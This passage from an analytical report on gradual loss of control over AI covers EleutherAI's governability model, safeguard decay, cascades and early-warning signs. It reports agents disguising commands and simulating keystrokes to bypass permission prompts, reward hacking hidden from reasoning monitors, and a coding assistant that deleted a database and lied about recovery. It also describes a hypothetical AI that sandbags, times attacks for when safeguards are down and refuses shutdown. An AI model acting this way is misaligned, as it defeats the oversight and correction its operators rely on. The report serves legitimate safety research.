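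Changes in self-propagation and leakage over time have a clearer effect. For example, a new way for faults to spread might work for a few months until developers block it. EleutherAI reran its simulations with both varying and counted the worlds in which the uncooperative share ended below 10%.

| Volatility | Very large swings are rare | Very large swings are more common |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 35% |
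| Moderate (20%) | 29% | 25% |
| High (40%) | 27% | 20% |

The central path is much closer to takeover than to safety, so bad luck matters more than an equal amount of good luck. A temporary rise in leakage is less serious than a permanent one, but it could still let uncooperative AI cause irreversible harm.

These results come from a model, and EleutherAI chose the amounts of volatility in it instead of measuring them. It calls the analysis exploratory. The figures also depend on the wide ranges behind the original 35%, so the fall from 35% to 20% is more informative than either number.

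### A sudden jump in leakage

Trouble arrives much more abruptly in *AI 2027* than in the governability model. An AI system called Agent-3 tries to make its successor, Agent-4, follow the company's rules but cannot tell whether it has succeeded. Agent-4 plans to make the next system loyal to itself. This change takes four to six months, during which effective AI labour grows about sevenfold.

EleutherAI represents Agent-4 with a leakage rate of 0.9. At that rate, monitoring and repair must both rise thirtyfold to keep the uncooperative share near 10%. Solving the long-run equations for a share of exactly 10% shows that the required monitoring and repair increase with leakage.

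| Leakage | New uncooperative labour that repairs must intercept | Increase needed in both monitoring and repair | AI production left after repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.062 (central) | 39% | 1.7 times | 96% |
| 0.25 | 74% | 6 times | 83% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 13 times | 66% |
| 0.9 | 96% | 33 times | 39% |

The last column shows lost production, which the thirtyfold figure does not include. At a leakage rate of 0.9, developers would lose about three fifths of their production because repairs destroy most of the labour they intercept. A company under competitive pressure would find that loss hard to accept even if it could afford the monitoring.

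EleutherAI warns that leakage rates of 0.8 and 0.99 would give sharply different results. The same equations give an increase of about 26 times at 0.8 and 41 times at 0.99, so the requirement is very large throughout that range. The result depends far more on whether the leakage rate is 0.062 or 0.9.

In one ending of *AI 2027*, people regain control by slowing AI progress and putting more effort into safety. EleutherAI reads this as cutting progress to roughly a tenth of its previous speed and increasing safety effort about tenfold. The slowdown allows ten times as much monitoring and repair for each doubling of AI labour. If safety output grows with the square root of effort, the extra effort multiplies this by about 3.2, giving about 32 times as much in total. EleutherAI finds the close match surprising and says it chose the leakage rate before seeing the result. But the inputs come from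 a loose reading of a story, so the match doesn't confirm either account.

EleutherAI also says that leakage might rise, because an AI system trying to gain market share has more reason to break the law or mislead people than one trying to score well on a test. But it assumes that leakage will stay constant, because its estimate of current leakage already draws on tests designed to create conflicts between a system's goal and acting legally or honestly.

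A jump to 0.9 is conjecture. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable AI progress was about 65% as fast as in the AI 2027 scenario, and they later raised this estimate to about 75%. The comparison tests the scenario's timetable and provides little evidence about whether a system like Agent-4 would turn against its makers.

### How safeguards decay

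A company's safeguards can also weaken even when its AI hasn't changed. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* draws on the work of Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer who studied accidents in other industries. Organisations often grow complacent when nothing goes wrong. People's mental models of how a system works can also become outdated. An insurer's managers might still think of their software as a tool for sorting claims long after an update allowed it to refuse them.

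A related problem is the normalisation of deviance, in which people break a safety rule, suffer no harm, and gradually treat the breach as normal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term to explain the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. NASA had repeatedly seen damage to the rubber seals in the shuttle's boosters, but kept flying because earlier flights had returned safely.

A period without accidents is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. A company with a 10% chance of a serious accident each year has a 73% chance of avoiding one for three years, compared with 97% for a company with a 1% annual chance. Three years without an accident do little to distinguish the riskier company from the safer one, but may lead both to relax their rules.

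Carlucci and colleagues describe how this could happen inside an AI company whose agents write its code. Staff grant exceptions to security rules, remove alerts that never seem to catch anything, and keep the same number of reviewers while the amount of code grows. Each decision is reasonable, but the same pressures drive all of them, so every safeguard weakens at once. If four independent safeguards each miss 10% of problems, together they miss one in 10,000. Doubling each miss rate to 20% raises that to 16 in 10,000.

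The standard people use to judge the AI may also shift. Once agents have written much of a company's code, tests and documentation, a later agent's work will look normal if it repeats their mistakes. Human reviewers also tend to read an agent's explanation alongside its code, which makes them more likely to check whether the code matches the explanation than whether the change is a good idea.

Monitoring can suddenly fall behind when a company replaces its coding agent with a more capable one but leaves its monitors tuned to the old one. Carlucci and colleagues found that published safety frameworks name someone who can expand an AI system's use before a full audit, but nobody with the corresponding power to narrow it. Companies may have given someone that power without saying so, but if they haven't, expanding AI's role will be easier than reducing it.

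This kind of decay has been documented in older industries but is still conjecture for AI companies. Carlucci and colleagues relied on public documents about how safeguards should operate and did not observe how staff use them. They also report that OpenAI monitored about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic and escalated roughly 1,000 moderately serious cases in five months. This is evidence of continued vigilance, and continuing to find problems gives a company less reason to become complacent.

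After an accident, organisations often fix only what triggered it. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization* recommends regular audits, as well as checks whenever a system changes, because neglected safeguards could otherwise fail when something else goes wrong.

### Cascades between sectors

A failure in one sector can also cause failures in others. Hospitals and banks depend on electricity and telecommunications, and many could come to depend on the same few AI models. If a model used by several insurers stopped approving claims after a flood, builders would go unpaid and might abandon repairs, while homeowners could struggle to pay their mortgages.

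Stronger connections between sectors let each failure cause more further failures, which can sharply increase the total. If each failure causes an average of 0.5 further failures, one initial failure leads to $1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + \dots = 2$ failures in total. If the average rises to 0.8, the total is 5. Above 1, the cascade can keep growing until it runs out of sectors to reach. AI could raise this average by connecting systems that used to work separately, or lower it by detecting faults sooner.

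Connected sectors can also delay each other's recovery. Engineers need telephones to coordinate repairs to a power grid, while telephone networks need power. If AI systems run both and people have forgotten how to operate them by hand, each sector may have to wait for the other.

Cascades have happened within single sectors. The Iberian blackout and the flash crash both spread through connected systems, but electricity and share prices recovered quickly. A cascade of AI failures between sectors is still conjecture, and the two systems-safety papers don't estimate its likelihood. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization* leaves interactions between separate AI systems for future work, while Carlucci and colleagues study a single company. Testing the idea would require data on how often failures spread between sectors and whether AI makes this more common.

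### AI that acts strategically

These processes could occur without an AI system that plans to escape control, but such a system could exploit them. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* describes a system that behaves well when it suspects it is being tested and waits for a better opportunity to pursue its own aims. It might hide some abilities so that people choose weaker safeguards, or refuse a shutdown command by claiming that the sender was an impostor.

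A system that chooses when to act can defeat safeguards that work well against random faults. Suppose four independent safeguards are each down for one hour in ten. All four are then down together for about one hour in 10,000, or one hour every 14 months. A random fault is very unlikely to occur in that hour, but a system that could tell when the safeguards were down could wait for it. A company could make this harder by hiding some safeguards and changing them unpredictably.

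A strategic system could also make a loss harder to reverse by attacking the people and systems trying to correct it. The governability model does not include this possibility.

Some of the necessary behaviour has already occurred. Carlucci and colleagues report that OpenAI's monitors caught coding agents disguising commands, splitting them up, or calling other copies of themselves to get round restrictions. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview simulated keystrokes to bypass requests for human permission. OpenAI acknowledges that its internal agents can read the code and documentation of their own safeguards.

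These observations show that agents can evade controls, but the agents may have done so only to finish the tasks they were given. The idea that an AI system would plan to wait for months and then disempower people remains conjecture. If developers replaced the system in the meantime, the plan could continue only if its successors shared its aim.

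## Whether the approach of a threshold could be detected

People would have time to respond to a threshold if something measurable changed before society reached it. Some systems do change in this way, recovering more slowly from small shocks as they approach a threshold. The signs available for AI are less direct, and training can remove the evidence that monitors rely on.

### Critical slowing down

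Researchers call this slower recovery critical slowing down. In the illustrative equation for a society's control, a small loss of control shrinks at the rate $1-a$, where $a$ is the pressure that erodes control. It therefore shrinks to about 37% of its original size in time $1/(1-a)$.

| Pressure, $a$ | Recovery time in years | Correlation between one year and the next | Typical fluctuation, compared with $a = 0.3$ |
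|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 0.74 | 1.5 times |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.95 | 3.7 times |

If the shocks are small, control stays close to 1 in all three rows, so its level gives little warning. The last two columns show how an observer could notice the change without identifying individual shocks. When recovery is slow, one shock has not faded before the next arrives, so each year's reading resembles the last and the fluctuations grow. The correlation between successive readings, called lag-1 autocorrelation, is a common measure of this slowing in recovery.

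Measuring this correlation well takes a lot of data. With one reading a year, an observer would need about 80 readings at a pressure of 0.3 and another 80 at 0.7 to tell the two pressures apart reliably.

Critical slowing down gives no warning if a single large shock or a sudden jump in pressure tips a society into decline. Slowing can also be a false alarm, because a society that used to regain 20% of its lost resilience each year and now regains 10% may have no threshold at all.

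### A test on damaged drones

Van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Early warning signals for loss of control*, tested the idea on two small quadcopters. The paper uses "loss of control" in the engineering sense, meaning that a machine and its controller become unstable together. Controllers can hide gradual damage by compensating for it until they no longer can.

Researchers damaged the propeller blades of an autonomous drone in steps. With 10% damage, the drone followed its course almost as well as an undamaged one. At 15%, it sometimes flew away out of control in demanding conditions, and at about 30% it did so consistently.

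However, the autocorrelation of the first drone's rotor speeds had already risen. Across 247 flights, readings with 10% damage were higher than readings without damage about 59% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. With 15% damage, the figure was 76%. Autocorrelation also rose with damage in the second drone, which had a human pilot, ran more tolerant software, and could hover with 55% damage.

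This is good evidence that slowing can reveal hidden damage in a real machine, even without a mathematical model of it. But 59% is not much better than a coin toss, so a single reading from a slightly damaged drone would be a weak warning. Van Beers and colleagues also note that the method doesn't show how far away the threshold is or what is causing the instability. It requires a healthy system for comparison, and someone has to know which variable to measure.

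### From drones to societies

Van Beers and colleagues suggest that the method could work for reactors, aircraft and self-driving cars. They don't extend it to societies, where each of its requirements is harder to meet. A drone can record its rotor speeds many times a second, while a country may have only a few comparable failures in a decade. There are also no records from a society that automated safely to use as a healthy comparison.

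It is also unclear which variable to measure. Suppose an insurer tracks how quickly it clears a backlog of claims after a storm. Once software assesses the claims, the backlog will probably clear faster, even if staff can no longer recognise a wrongful refusal. The insurer would then look more resilient while losing control. It would learn more by measuring how long people take to get a faulty rule changed.

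The tree-ring study of Pueblo societies is the best evidence that slowing can precede social change, since it found slower recovery before four of five transformations. But the researchers had centuries of data and knew when each transformation had happened, and people looking for a warning in their own society would have neither advantage.

In EleutherAI's governability model, recovery from a disturbance takes too long for a slowdown in recovery to be a useful warning. Near the central plateau, where about 25% of AI labour is uncooperative, the model's equations imply that a small disturbance takes roughly four years to shrink to 37% of its size. AI labour that doubled every five months would grow nearly 800-fold in that time.

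Critical slowing down is a more promising warning sign for parts of society that face frequent, similar shocks, such as a power grid or a claims department, than for civilisation as a whole.

### Observed misbehaviour as a warning

EleutherAI studied a simpler warning sign, whether monitors detect more misbehaviour than they do today. In 35% of its simulated worlds, less than 10% of AI labour ends up uncooperative, which counts here as a good outcome. When AI labour equals human labour, the chance of a good outcome is 60% if monitors detect no more misbehaviour than today and 29% if they detect more. The same test predicts outcomes better when AI labour is five times human labour, where the chances are 79% and 22% respectively.

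These percentages imply roughly the following results for every 1,000 worlds.

| AI labour compared with human labour | Observed misbehaviour | Worlds that end well | Worlds that end badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | At or below today's level | 115 | 80 |
| Equal | Above today's level | 235 | 570 |
| Five times | At or below today's level | 180 | 50 |
| Five times | Above today's level | 170 | 600 |

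The test misses few bad worlds but raises many false alarms. At the earlier date, it gives a warning in about two thirds of the worlds that would have ended well anyway, and at the later date in about half. A government that stopped AI development whenever observed misbehaviour rose would often do so unnecessarily, although a less drastic response, such as extra monitoring, might still be worthwhile.

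Waiting for the better test takes about another year at EleutherAI's central growth rate, and some worlds fail before then. Among the worlds where the uncooperative share ends above 20%, a quarter have passed 20% by the time AI labour is twice human labour.

EleutherAI gives two reasons why the test works even though uncooperative AI tries to avoid detection. Much of the difficulty of monitoring comes from the growing complexity of AI systems, so a little extra evasion makes only a small difference at first. Uncooperative systems also need time to develop new ways of hiding, and monitors can detect some of their misbehaviour in the meantime.

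A sudden failure should therefore be visible in monitoring data. If monitors detect only 10% of misbehaviour and the true rate jumps from 5% to 50%, the observed rate jumps from 0.5% to 5%, which would be hard to overlook. EleutherAI predicts that the observed rate will rise sharply and then fall as the new systems learn to hide their misbehaviour. A gradual failure is harder to see because evasion can increase as fast as misbehaviour.

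### Why a clean record never proves safety

An observed misbehaviour rate of 2.5% is consistent with a true rate of 5% if monitors detect half of all misbehaviour, or 25% if they detect a tenth. In EleutherAI's simulations, every good path had a bad counterpart whose observed rate stayed within two percentage points of the good path's indefinitely. A high observed rate is more conclusive, because if monitors correctly identify misbehaviour in 20% of AI labour, the true rate must be at least 20%.

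A record can also become cleaner because training has taught a model not to mention what it is doing. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes this happening in a small training run, separate from any production model. Cheng (2026) quotes the main results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Google was penalising the model for taking shortcuts to a high score instead of doing the task properly, and the penalty was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

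| Change during training | Result |
|---|---|
| Language about shortcuts in the written reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Rose by 26% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mentioning them | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone who searched the reasoning for open discussion of shortcuts would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half, when it had grown by about a quarter. A monitor that relied on the model's admissions could have caught at most 89% of shortcuts at the start and 64% at the end.

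In a comparable run, after Google hid the reasoning from the penalty, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty caused the silence, although this is only one small run. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the case as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

Avoiding that mistake may not be enough. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports a similar result with openly available models and a different, common penalty that discourages a model from departing far from its original behaviour. The models learned to take shortcuts while their reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem.

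*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) explains why penalties based on imperfect monitoring can encourage violations that go undetected. Suppose an AI agent earns 10 points for finishing a task and loses 20 if a monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. If it obeys the rule, it finishes half the time and earns 5 points on average. If it breaks the rule, it always finishes and earns $10 - 20q$ on average, where $q$ is the chance of detection. Breaking the rule therefore earns more on average whenever $q$ is below 25%. Training then favours violations that the monitor misses, and more training can make the agent better at them. A better monitor raises $q$ only until the agent learns to evade it.

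This makes recent good news harder to interpret. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, December 2026) covered a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The models may well have improved, and a lower observed rate is a favourable sign by EleutherAI's test. But a lower rate is more convincing if the developer can show that its monitors still catch as large a share of the cheating as before.

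### Auditing old models with new tools

EleutherAI proposes a way to estimate how much misbehaviour monitors miss. Developers would save their old models and audit them again as auditing tools improved. A saved model cannot learn new ways to hide its misbehaviour, so better tools should find more of it until little is left. The final figure would be close to the true rate, and comparing it with the original audit would show how much that audit missed.

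In the governability model, observability for a saved model is $m/(m+e)$, where $m$ is the strength of the auditing tools and $e$ is the model's fixed ability to escape notice. This table applies the formula to two models that look identical today.

| Strength of tools, compared with today | Observed rate if the true rate is 5% | Observed rate if the true rate is 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 2.5% | 2.5% |
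| 2 times | 3.3% | 4.5% |
| 4 times | 4.0% | 7.7% |
| 8 times | 4.4% | 11.8% |
| 16 times | 4.7% | 16.0% |

The safer model's results soon level off while the other model's keep rising, so developers could learn something useful well before they knew either model's true rate.

Some evidence supports the first part of this prediction. Anthropic has repeatedly tested the same models with newer versions of an auditing toolkit called Petri, and the models' scores for misaligned behaviour have tended to rise and haven't yet levelled off. The rise suggests that the older audits missed some misbehaviour. But the AI models that judge the results also changed, so part of the rise could come from stricter judging. The scores are also ratings from 1 to 10, not rates of misbehaviour.

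A levelling off in discoveries of new misbehaviour could be misleading too, because auditing tools may have stopped improving or may share a blind spot with the tools they replaced. EleutherAI therefore checks both that new tools keep finding new problems in recent models and that they find few more in old ones. A sufficiently capable system could in principle produce both signs, but only by controlling very carefully which of its faults auditors found.

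In practice, developers would have to save both each model and the work it did, because new tests might put an old model in situations it never faced. Saving this work would be hard because AI agents often search the web, and it is difficult to save the web as it was on a given day.

The audit results would also arrive late, perhaps after AI labour had grown many times over. EleutherAI suggests, as one remedy, building new AI with older models whose faults are better understood, instead of the newest ones. This would make the audits more relevant, but a company that did it alone could fall behind its competitors.

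### Indicators and warning levels

In February 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology proposed a broader warning system, borrowing a method that intelligence agencies use to anticipate attacks. It lists seven indicators to watch for:

- scheming, in which a system secretly pursues its own goals while appearing aligned;
- manipulation of vulnerable users or human operators;
- deception;
- self-preservation, such as resisting shutdown;
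- acquiring resources without permission;
- goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that works in training but causes harm elsewhere;
- drift, in which a system's behaviour gradually gets worse in use.

The number and seriousness of recorded cases then determine a warning level.

| Level | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| 0 | No recorded cases |
| 1 | Cases only in research or controlled tests |
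| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator |
| 3 | Consistent patterns across several incidents, or two indicators together |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
| 5 | Control mechanisms have failed, correction doesn't work, and harm is widespread |

Separating what people should look for from what they have seen is sensible, and a shared scale could help officials and engineers agree on a response in advance. But the levels are too vague to apply consistently. In one of the institute's examples, an AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database in 2025 despite instructions to change nothing. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records and falsely said that nobody could restore the data. The institute calls the incident isolated and quickly contained,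 which fits Level 2. But it also finds signs of deception, self-preservation and scheming, and showing three indicators in one case meets a criterion for Level 4. The institute doesn't say what level the world is at now.

The levels also depend on how many incidents people find and report, with no adjustment for the amount of AI use. If AI use doubled every five months and the rate of misbehaviour stayed the same, there would be about five times as many incidents after a year. A rising level could reflect wider use or better monitoring. Wider use can increase the total harm, but it calls for a different response from a rise in the rate of misbehaviour.

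For gradual loss of control, the scale's most serious omission is that none of its seven indicators measures whether people can still correct AI systems. All seven describe how the systems behave. An insurer could dismiss its last adjuster and depend entirely on its software without triggering any of them. If people gradually lost influence to systems that did what their operators asked, the scale would therefore miss much of that loss.

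The institute also acknowledges that loss of control could happen in ways nobody has foreseen, that dangerous systems may already be in wide use by Level 4, and that AI may act too quickly for people to intervene.

Regulators could fill part of the gap by recording delays like those in the Medicare case: how long people take to discover each serious fault, tell those affected and repair it. If similar faults took longer to correct each year, society's ability to correct them would be weakening, whether or not it was near a threshold. The comparison would have to allow for newer faults being harder to fix, and it would leave out faults that nobody had found.
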